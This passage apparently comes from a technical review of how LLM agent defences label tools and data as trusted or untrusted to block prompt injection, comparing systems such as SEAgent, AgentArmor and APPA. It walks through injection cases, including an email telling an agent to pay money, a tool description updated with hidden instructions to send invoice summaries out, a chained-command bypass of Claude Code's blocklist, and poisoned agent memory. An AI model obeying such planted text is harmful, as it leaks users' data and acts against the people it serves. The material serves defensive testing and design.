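The metadata could also label individual fields. JSONPath, a notation for selecting parts of structured data, can pick out the same field in every record. For the support tickets described earlier, the metadata might label `$.tickets[*].status` as trusted and `$.tickets[*].message` as untrusted.

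A label assigned by field path works only while the data keeps the same structure. If the supplier renames the field from "message" to "body", the path for untrusted text matches nothing, and customers' messages get the framework's default label. If that default is "trusted", a routine update would expose the agent to prompt injection without anyone changing a label.

### Compulsory tags and the value "unsure"

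*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing MCP's optional hints with compulsory tags. Every server would have to declare at least what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted.

In their main example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the colleagues involved, even though there is no attacker. If the calendar server had tagged the appointment's title as private, the enforcement code could have blocked the flow from the title to the email.

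A server can't always tell whether a title is sensitive, so a tag can also have the value "unsure". If a title's is_PII (personally identifiable information) tag is "unsure", for example, the framework would ask the user to confirm before the email goes out. An explicit "unsure" shows that somebody considered the question, whereas a missing optional annotation could mean either that the supplier was uncertain or that they never considered it. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, also has a label for unknown data, but it relies on a registered procedure to resolve it.

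Compulsory tags would fill in the gaps, but not necessarily accurately. A supplier may tag output as "verified" rather than "unsure" because that leads to fewer prompts for its customers. If a scrupulous supplier tags most of its output as "unsure", its customers will face constant prompts.

Doshi and colleagues expect that companies can usually trust the labels on tools they build themselves. For tools from an open market, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring the labels to be certified. They also hope that some labels may eventually be verified against a tool's code.

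They tested their proposal with a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Alloy's analyser checks every possible run up to a fixed length. Without policies, it quickly found runs in which private data leaked into an external email. With policies and confirmation steps, it found none. However, the labels in such a model define which data is private, so a wrong label can't show up as a leak. The test supports the enforcement rules but provides no evidence about how accurately suppliers would fill in the tags.

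### How well can a language model label tools?

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared labels from a language model with labels from people. Their defence, SEAgent, records how information flows between agents and tools, and blocks a call if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern. The patterns refer to five labels on each tool. Three describe what the tool acts on, what kind of action it takes and how sensitive that action is. The other two mark its output as general or personal, and as trusted or unfiltered.

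Ji and colleagues would prefer developers or service providers to assign these labels, since they have access to the internal specifications. Their benchmarks lacked such details, so a model drafted the labels and people corrected them. To check this method, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1 and human annotators the same information about what each of 80 InjecAgent tools does, its inputs and its outputs.

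They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of tools on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Overall, kappa was 0.9456. It was 1 for the object a tool acts on, 0.9217 for integrity, 0.8884 for the type of action, 0.8723 for privacy and 0.7670 for sensitivity.

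These figures are high, but kappa counts all disagreements equally, and only labelling an untrusted tool as trusted makes an attack easier. Suppose people mark 34 of 80 tools as trusted and 46 as untrusted. The table compares two hypothetical models that each disagree with them about three tools.

| | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Both say trusted | 31 | 34 |
| Both say untrusted | 46 | 43 |
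| Only the people say trusted | 3 | 0 |
| Only the model says trusted | 0 | 3 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Agreement expected by chance, p_e | 0.517 | 0.506 |
| Kappa | 0.922 | 0.924 |

If the people are right, the permissive model has created three openings for prompt injection, yet its kappa is slightly higher.

For integrity, a kappa of 0.9217 on 80 tools corresponds to three disagreements between o1 and the human labellers, and in the published labels o1 was stricter each time. The human labellers trusted saved payment methods from Amazon, the user's location from Google Maps, and search results from a password manager, but o1 marked all three as unfiltered. The prompt's instruction to be cautious about marking output as trusted may have contributed.

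Some of o1's other labels were too permissive. It rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while people rated it moderate. SEAgent's main rule against injection ignores low-sensitivity tools, so with o1's label an attacker's text could have sent the browser to a phishing page. o1 also labelled the output of a tool that updates a Facebook profile as general, while people labelled it personal. With o1's label, the rule against emailing private data would not apply to that output.

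The test was also too small to rule out dangerous integrity errors. Such an error was possible only on the roughly 46 tools that people had marked as untrusted. A model that wrongly trusts 2% of such tools would still label all 46 correctly about 39% of the time (0.98⁴⁶). The o1 result is therefore compatible with the 2% error rate used in the earlier calculation, which gave an organisation with 80 tools an 80% chance of wrongly trusting at least one. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is also compatible with a rate as high as about 6%.

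Agreement between the people and the model does not show that a label is correct, because both worked from the same descriptions. Both marked the investment holdings from one brokerage tool as trusted and those from another as unfiltered. The descriptions may justify the difference, but neither the people nor the model could check who can write to the two systems. The tools also belong to well-known services such as Gmail and Venmo, and a company's own database with a one-line description would probably be harder to label.

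SEAgent then stopped every attack in its tests on InjecAgent and AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, it used the human label wherever the two labellers disagreed, so that result doesn't show how safe the model's draft labels would have been on their own. A model did much worse at the related task of writing safety rules. Wang, Li and Tian report that rules generated for a system called AgentSpec covered only about 71% of the necessary constraints.

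Human correction can also make labels worse. On API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest that in a real deployment, labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent this. But almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then reach the tool that records health data by editing an article the agent reads. Keeping Wikipedia's original label and asking the user to confirm the two calls would have been safer.

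### Labelling while the agent runs

SEAgent's labels are fixed before the agent starts, but some data appears only during a run. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that labels both tools and data. Its tool registry lists each tool's inputs, outputs and side effects, and rates their expected confidentiality and integrity as low, medium or high. For example, the entry for a tool that copies a code repository records that the tool creates a folder on the computer, a side effect that the agent's conversation may never mention. A separate data registry labels files, web addresses and other items as they appear, using the tool registry or an automatic scanner. AgentArmor can also generate registry entries automatically to reduce developers' work.

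AgentArmor's evaluation measures the whole system, and none of its five research questions concerns the accuracy of the registry's labels. On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 3% and completed 72% of tasks, compared with 73% for the undefended agent. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to tasks where the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file. They also assume that tools don't misreport their output, so the results don't apply to a server that does.

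AgentArmor also uses a language model to infer which earlier text led to each tool call, and the call inherits that text's labels. In one example, a user asks for Alex's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send Alex ten dollars. The model traces the payment to the email, which has low integrity, so AgentArmor blocks it. If the email had misled the model into tracing the payment to the user's request, the payment would have inherited high integrity. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the model's reasoning and that attackers may be able to exploit this.

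The risk of manipulation depends on what the labelling model reads. SEAgent's labeller reads only tool descriptions, so someone who plants text in an inbox can't influence it, but the supplier who writes the descriptions can. SEAgent's prompt allows the trusted label for output that a trusted third party has verified, so a dishonest supplier could falsely claim this verification in the description.

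Agents that operate a web browser need labels for the parts of a page, which have no tool descriptions. Showing a language model only the page's structure, with the text removed, could keep attackers from influencing these labels. For example, an online shop's product pages share a template with places for the name, price and customer reviews. From the template alone, a model could write a rule that marks everything in the review section as untrusted. The rule would cover every product, and reviewers couldn't influence it.

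The structure might not reveal that outside sellers write the product names on this site. If the model misses that region, every page that uses the template will present sellers' text as trusted. Small error rates add up, as they did with the 80 tools. If each template has five untrusted regions and the model has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, it will miss at least one region in about 10% of templates.

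The effect of a missed region depends on how the agent reads the page. If the main model reads the whole page, the reviews taint the context anyway, and the mistake does no harm. If the framework stores the reviews in a variable to keep the context clean, as FIDES does, a malicious product name can reach the planning model in a context that still counts as trusted. Labelling regions separately therefore lets the agent complete more tasks, but removes the accidental protection of having the reviews taint the whole context. The opposite error is less serious: if the model wrongly marks prices as untrusted, the agent will need approval to buy the cheapest item.

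### Who can lie, who can err and who can check

| Labeller | Who could lie | Likely errors | Who can check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | An insider, though most developers have no reason to | Overlooking outsiders who can write to a source, or relaxing a label after complaints | Colleagues who manage the data source |
| Tool server | The supplier, or an attacker who has taken over the server | Describing the tool's reach instead of the text's authors, or misjudging how a customer uses the tool | The developer, if the supplier provides code or documentation |
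| Language model | The supplier, through the tool's description, or an attacker whose text the model reads | Guessing from an incomplete description, or repeating one mistake across similar tools | The developer, one tool at a time |

Developers are best placed to make the final decision on labels, because they can ask the people who manage each source and usually gain nothing from a false label. Servers and models can still do much of the preparation. A server can report facts that nobody else has, such as which account wrote each record. A model can draft labels for hundreds of tools and flag where its draft differs from the server's declaration.

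A framework can combine the server's and the model's labels, so that a source provisionally counts as trusted only if both mark it as trusted. Suppose each wrongly marks 5% of untrusted sources as trusted. If their mistakes were independent, the combined label would be wrong for only 0.05², or 0.25%, of those sources. But a model that relies on the server's description will tend to repeat the server's mistakes, and if it repeats all of them, the rate stays at 5%.

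The joined label also marks a trustworthy source as untrusted whenever either labeller does. If each independently makes this mistake for 10% of trustworthy sources, the joined label makes it for 1 − 0.9², or 19%. To correct these labels, the developer needs to know who can write to each source. The four MCP annotations don't include this information, and a model can supply it only if somebody has written it down.

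## How can a configuration be checked before and after deployment?

A program can find a missing label by reading the configuration, but to find a false label it has to compare the label with something outside the configuration, such as a record of who can write to the source. Most available checks don't make this comparison, so they are better at finding missing labels and needless blocking than at finding wrongly trusted sources.

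### Leaving a label unknown

APPA, a system by Kravchenko and colleagues, deals with forgotten labels at design time. Developers can deploy it with some tools unlabelled and label them later, which Kravchenko and colleagues call gradual annotation. For each run, APPA keeps an established label L, which combines the labels of all the labelled data the agent has read, and a set U of sources whose labels are unknown. Reading unlabelled data adds its source to U and leaves L unchanged.

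A cast is a procedure that a developer registers to supply a missing label. Its ceiling is the most permissive label it may return.

Suppose a purchasing agent has an unlabelled tool, get_vendor_note, which returns notes from a supplier database. Suppliers can edit these notes through a web portal. A run could go like this:

1. The run starts with L trusted and U empty.
2. The agent reads a note. L stays trusted, and U now contains the note.
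3. The agent saves a draft order. That tool has no policy on trust, so the call runs.
4. The agent calls pay_vendor, which requires a trusted context. APPA can't decide without the note's label, so it looks for a cast.

The table shows what happens next with different casts.

| Registered cast | Ceiling | Label returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | The call fails, and APPA reports that the note's label is not established |
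| Looks up which account last edited the note | trusted | untrusted, because a supplier edited it | The call fails |
| Asks a text classifier whether the note looks safe | untrusted | trusted | APPA rejects the label because it exceeds the ceiling, and the call fails |
| Looks up who owns the database | trusted | trusted, because the company owns it | The payment runs |

The last cast makes the usual mistake of labelling a source by the system it comes from. Let λ be the label a cast returns and λᵤ the label the developer would have given the source in a complete configuration. In APPA's ordering, more restrictive labels are lower. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that gradual annotation never permits a call that the complete configuration would block, provided that

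λ ≤ ceiling and λ ≤ λᵤ.

APPA checks the first condition every time but assumes that the cast meets the second. Even a cast that satisfies both still depends on λᵤ being correct, and the developer could have got that wrong too.

Gradual annotation therefore catches missing labels but not incorrect ones. It also helps a developer decide what to label first, because the developer can see from a failed call which unlabelled source a protected tool needs. With a fixed default, like those in Agent Framework, a source that the developer forgot to label looks the same as one deliberately given the default label.

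### What APPA's evaluation tested

Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 benchmark episodes with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash). Of these, 3,600 used AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks that includes poisoned memory and data theft, and 3,000 used their own 20 corporate workflows. In half the episodes, the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data.

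No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes run with APPA's protection on. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. Without protection, between 40% and 69.2% of the AgentThreatBench attacks succeeded under the encouraging prompt.

The 1,320 episodes repeat 44 task designs, so they are not independent. Counting each design once, zero successful attacks puts the true attack success rate below about 6.6% with 95% confidence. Treating every episode as independent would lower that limit to about 0.23%.

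The evaluation provides little evidence about gradual annotation. Kravchenko and colleagues removed child branches and recovery suggestions to measure their effects, but they didn't remove unknown labels, and they assumed that the tool declarations were accurate.

Kravchenko and colleagues' comparison includes a measured example of a missing rule. They configured Microsoft's version of FIDES to track labels and check sinks, but left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked. Under the ordinary prompt, the FIDES agent completed all 150 memory episodes, while APPA completed 71. Under the encouraging prompt, 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against the FIDES agent and none against APPA. Because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the configuration, the result isn't evidence against FIDES in general. A developer who compared only task completion would have chosen the agent with the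 missing rule.

### Scanning the program and its tools

Static taint analysis examines an agent's program without running it and looks for paths from untrusted sources to dangerous sinks. DeepClause's *Static taint analysis for LLM agents* describes a small example. DeepClause turns a plain-language description of an agent into a program in a language based on Prolog. Its analyser marks parameters, user input and model output as untrusted, then marks any variable computed from marked data, repeating this until it finds no more to mark. It then reports marked data that reaches a sink, rating the problem critical if the sink is a command-running tool, high severity if it is the system prompt, and medium severity if it is the conversation history.

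The analyser can find a path that no test run took. But its lists of sources and sinks are fixed, so they may omit a company's own deployment tool that can run commands. It also examines each clause of the program separately, so it may miss a case where one clause reads a user's text and passes it to another that runs it as a command. It doesn't recognise code that makes input safe, so some warnings will be false. An optional second stage uses a language model to judge the warnings in context. The post reports no measurements of either stage.

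Other scans check which tools an agent has. Invariant Labs, a research division of the security company Snyk, calls its method toxic flow analysis and has released a preview in MCP-scan. According to Snyk, an agent is vulnerable if it can read text from an attacker, read private data and send data out. The triage agent can do all three, so a scan using only these conditions would flag it even with correct labels and policies. The scan helps find agents that need careful configuration, but it relies on the tools being classified correctly. If a support-ticket reader is classified as internal, the scan misses the dangerous combination.

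A scan can also run a tool instead of relying on its description. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that runs an untrusted MCP tool in a restricted environment and reports whether outside data appears in its prompts, messages or results. This could expose a supposed calculator that returns text from a website. The system misses behaviour that the test doesn't trigger, such as a website lookup that happens only on certain dates. The evidence consists of case studies, a comparison with static analysis and a small benchmark.

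### What a type checker can prove

ELBA, the system by Zhou and colleagues, type-checks each Haskell program an agent writes before running it. Types describe the kind of data a function accepts and returns, and the compiler rejects a program whose types don't match. The check stops agents from bypassing a labelled interface.

Suppose a developer gives a refund agent these two functions:

```haskell
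fetchTicket :: TicketId -> SupportIO (Trusted Ticket)
refund      :: Trusted Ticket -> SupportIO ()
```

In the first line, fetchTicket takes a ticket number and returns a trusted ticket. In the second, refund accepts only a trusted ticket. SupportIO limits the program to these two operations and ordinary computation. The developer hides the code that creates Trusted values, so fetchTicket is the only way to get one. If the agent writes a program that builds a ticket from the text of an email and passes it to refund, the compiler rejects the program.

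For every program that passes, the check proves that each refunded ticket came from fetchTicket, but not that the ticket deserves trust. If customers write part of each ticket, or if the company starts accepting tickets through a public form, neither line of code changes and the same programs still pass, because the compiler has no information about who can write to the ticket system. The type name FromTicketSystem would describe the proof more accurately than Trusted.

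Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the same technique with an agent that may write only bibliography entries fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In 100 tasks, none of its 925 citations had invented details, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an agent with an ordinary web search tool. If DBLP contained a mistake, the first agent would copy it.

When ELBA enforces information-flow policies, the types ensure that every operation goes through the information-flow library, LIO, but LIO compares labels only while the program runs. For example, a program that fetches a page from an untrusted site and then writes to a protected channel passes the type check but stops with an error at the write. The developer therefore has to run the agent to find out which tasks a policy blocks.

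The type check prevents a kind of mistake that affects rules based on the text of commands. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault reported in March 2026 in which Claude Code checked only the first of several chained commands against its list of forbidden ones, so a forbidden command could get through if it followed a harmless one.

### Why a dry run finds only one kind of error

Microsoft suggests starting Agent Framework in its dry-run mode, which never blocks a call, and checking the audit log to see what enforcement would have blocked. It suggests turning enforcement on once the false-positive rate is acceptable.

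A call appears in such a log only if its label breaks the policy, so data wrongly labelled untrusted adds entries, while data wrongly labelled trusted keeps out calls that should appear. Suppose the triage agent runs 100 times in a week without any attack. The log would include the 30 runs in which it edits a file after reading an internal handbook wrongly labelled untrusted, but not the 50 in which it edits a file after reading strangers' issues wrongly labelled trusted.

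| | Log entries from the handbook | Log entries from issues |
|---|---|---|
| The current labels | 30 | 0 |
| Handbook corrected | 0 | 0 |
| Both corrected | 0 | 50 |

The developer sees 30 false positives, corrects the handbook's label and gets an empty log. Correcting the issues' label as well would add 50 entries, all of which would look like false positives because nobody attacked the agent that week. The configuration with the empty log is therefore the best of the three by the measure Microsoft suggests, even though it is the dangerous one.

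A developer can also use the same runs to find which calls depend on each trusted source. To do this, they change one trusted source at a time to untrusted, recalculate the labels, and see which calls would then fail. In the example, this would show that 50 file edits depend on trusting the issues, which is a good reason to check who can write issues. The recalculation is exact only if the main model would read the text under either label. If the framework would have hidden the newly untrusted text in a variable, the agent might have acted differently.

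Developers may also want to check that the log works during a dry run. According to Microsoft's list of options, the log records blocked calls and calls that needed approval, and a dry run produces neither. With hiding switched off, the developer can have the agent read a correctly labelled public issue and then call write_file. If no entry appears, an empty log from a dry run is not evidence that the agent's calls followed the policy.

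### Planting an instruction in every source

To look for wrongly trusted sources directly, a tester can play the part of the outsider. The test plants a harmless instruction with a unique marker in each source and checks which tools it can reach:

1. List every route by which outsiders can submit text, such as public issues, web forms, reviews and the support address.
2. Generate a random marker for each route, and search the agent's sources to confirm that it isn't already there.
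3. Submit an instruction through the outsider's own route, for example by emailing the support address. The instruction could ask the agent to create an empty file named after the marker. Inserting the text straight into the database would skip the copying that makes a source unsafe.
4. Start a fresh run, have the agent read only the source where the text ended up, and record the label it gets.
5. Request each protected tool in turn, using stand-ins that record the call without carrying it out.
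6. Start another run that reads anything the first one saved, and repeat the requests.

Reading only one source per test run prevents other untrusted data from hiding a configuration error. The tester should include a source that is certainly untrusted and one that only employees can edit as controls.

The test might show the following for a triage agent that also handles private issues and whose main model reads untrusted text directly. As before, post_comment has only a confidentiality rule.

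| Where the marked text came from | Integrity label recorded | write_file | post_comment | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's public issue | untrusted | held | runs | The label is correct, and the policy deliberately allows comments |
| An email copied into a private issue | trusted | runs | held | The source is wrongly trusted, and only its privacy label stops the comment |
| A private handbook page that only employees can edit | untrusted | held | held | The source is wrongly untrusted |
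| A public issue that the agent saved as a note | trusted | runs | runs | The note lost its label in storage |

A scripted program should request the tools in step 5, because a language model may ignore the planted instruction whatever its label. Kravchenko and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of AgentDojo's injections in 160 unprotected workspace runs, whereas GPT-4o had followed 31%. GPT-5.6 Luna also followed none in 60 more runs covering five kinds of attack. With a script, each combination of source and tool usually needs only one attempt, so 12 sources and 8 tools take 96 requests. Repeating some of these requests with several tool calls at once could reveal bugs that depend on timing.

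The test can miss a source if nobody knows that outsiders can write to it. To find some of these sources, the tester can submit the markers through every public form and address, wait a few days, and then search all the sources marked trusted. A match reveals a copying route that nobody had listed. An exact search won't find text that a program summarised or translated on the way.

No published evaluation of these defences appears to have tested source labels in this way, though several studies have used parts of the method. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes LLAnalyzer, which looks for private prompts leaking from programs that run language models on a user's own computer. It puts a fresh random identifier in each prompt, confirms that the identifier was absent beforehand, and later searches memory, files and network traffic for exact matches. Cai and colleagues' TaintBench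 includes 15 scenarios with explicit markers, but these test detectors, not a deployment's labels. Zhou and colleagues forced their models to obey injected text, which tests enforcement with the labels held fixed.

GitHub's specification for Agentic Workflows comes closest to requiring such a test. It recommends security tests with malicious inputs that attempt unauthorised operations, though it doesn't mention planting them in trusted sources. It also defines a staged mode, which previews an agent's changes without making them. A team could use that mode for the stand-in tools in step 5.

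### Looking for errors in the logs

After deployment, an agent's log contains real data from sources that the tester may have overlooked. The log has to include permitted calls, because a wrongly trusted source leads to calls that the policy allows. Microsoft's list of options implies that Agent Framework's log omits permitted calls, but elsewhere Microsoft writes that the log records labels and policy decisions for each call. A developer should check which is true before relying on the log to investigate an attack.

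Reviewing permitted calls at random is unlikely to find an attack. If one call in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one. Grouping the calls by the trusted sources in their context is more efficient, because thousands of calls may depend on a dozen sources, and the reviewer can check who wrote recent entries in each.

Software such as NeuroTaint can estimate which source influenced a call, but it needs a list of untrusted sources. If the auditor copies that list from the agent's configuration, the audit repeats the configuration's mistakes.

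There is little evidence on how well such audits work. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do. It found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from an agent's sources to its actions, and few systems that protect their logs against tampering. It also advises more caution about research on enforcement and auditing than about research on attributing claims to sources, because more of the enforcement and auditing work hasn't been peer reviewed. An agent that can edit its own logs could remove the evidence of an attack, so the logs should be stored where its tools can't write.

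### Memory saved under an old policy

Notes saved under a wrong label remain after the label is corrected, which is why GitHub uses the policy hash and separate memory branches described earlier. The name of each saved memory includes the workflow's integrity level and the first eight characters of a hash of its policy. If a maintainer raises the minimum from `unapproved` to `approved`, both parts of the name change, and the next run looks for memory under the new name.

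Before a run starts, GitHub copies the contents of every more trusted branch into the run's own branch, but nothing from less trusted ones. A run at `unapproved` can therefore read notes from `approved` and `merged` runs. If two notes conflict, GitHub keeps the more trusted version. If the copying fails, the workflow stops.

GitHub's specification leaves some openings, at least as written:

- **Changes that the hash misses.** The glossary says that the hash covers trusted users and bots, but the detailed rules reserve both fields for future use and leave them empty. Removing a user from the trusted list might then leave the hash unchanged, and later runs could read notes based on that user's text.
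- **A broad fallback.** If no memory matches the new name, GitHub tries shorter prefixes, and the last one is just `memory-`. This could match a memory saved under the old policy. GitHub keeps the fallback for migrating older files and says that a future version must remove it.
- **Old files with no history.** GitHub imports memory files from before this system into the `merged` branch, the most trusted one, although it acknowledges that nobody recorded their integrity. Runs at every level can then read them.

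Suppose an attacker's issue led an agent to save a false note about build failures before the upgrade. If GitHub imports it, the note will count as reviewed and merged content. Deleting old memories when upgrading, or after correcting a trust setting, avoids all three problems but also removes some useful notes. The specification includes compliance tests for the names, branches and hashes, but no experiments with poisoned memory.

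### Reviewing changes to tools and permissions

A correct configuration can become wrong when something it describes changes. In June 2026 Microsoft's incident response team described such a case as an attack pattern, without naming an affected organisation. A finance team's agent uses a third-party server to check the bank details on invoices. The team's service owner approves the server without a separate security review. Later, an update adds hidden instructions to the tool's description without changing its name or visible summary. The instructions tell the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to its next request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

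If the platform doesn't require a new approval when a description changes, the instructions take effect at once. An analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary to the server, and the server returns a normal-looking answer. Microsoft points out that each action is within the agent's permissions.

Microsoft recommends treating tool descriptions like system prompts and requiring a review when they change on critical agents. It also advises keeping an inventory of approved servers, giving each third-party server a documented owner, enabling only the tools an agent needs, and watching for new destinations or parameters in its calls. Microsoft's post contains no data on how often these measures catch a malicious update.

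A framework could automate part of this review by storing a hash of each tool's description and parameter list when someone approves the tool. If the hash no longer matches, the framework would disable the tool until someone reviews the change. The table shows which changes this check would detect.

| Change | What it can make wrong | Would the hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier rewrites a tool's description | The approval of the old wording | Yes |
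| The supplier adds an editing option to a tool that only read data | The tool's exemption from the integrity check | Yes |
| The supplier changes the server's code but not the description | The tool's label and its confidentiality ceiling | No |
| An administrator gives the agent access to another repository | The list of private data the agent can reach | No |
| The support desk starts copying emails into issues | The integrity label on issues | No |

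The agent's developer relies on the people who manage permissions and data sources to report changes, and those people may not know that the agent exists. Repeating the planted-instruction test on a schedule would give the developer another chance to notice a change, such as the support desk starting to import email.

GitHub computes a similar hash of the workflow file when it compiles the workflow, and checks it before the run. The check detects if a limit is removed between those two steps, but it misses a limit that was already absent at compile time because the hash still matches.

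### Registries that verify a supplier's claims

A registry could check servers once for many customers. Stacklok, which runs a curated registry of MCP servers, already checks signatures and confirms that a server's packaged software was built from the expected source code. In April 2026 its chief executive, Craig McLuckie, proposed that the registry also compare each tool's annotations with its code. A tool annotated as read-only shouldn't write anywhere, and one annotated as working in a closed domain shouldn't connect outside it.

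McLuckie describes this as a "natural next step", but according to the Q&A at the end of his post, Stacklok has already verified the annotations in its registry. The post does not give the number of servers checked or false annotations found.

Checking the code would catch a catalogue server falsely labelled as working in a closed domain, but not the customer database search described earlier, whose annotation is accurate even though strangers write some of the text it returns. A registry's approval covers only the version it examined. If a supplier runs the server on its own computers, customers need some other way to confirm that it is still running that version.
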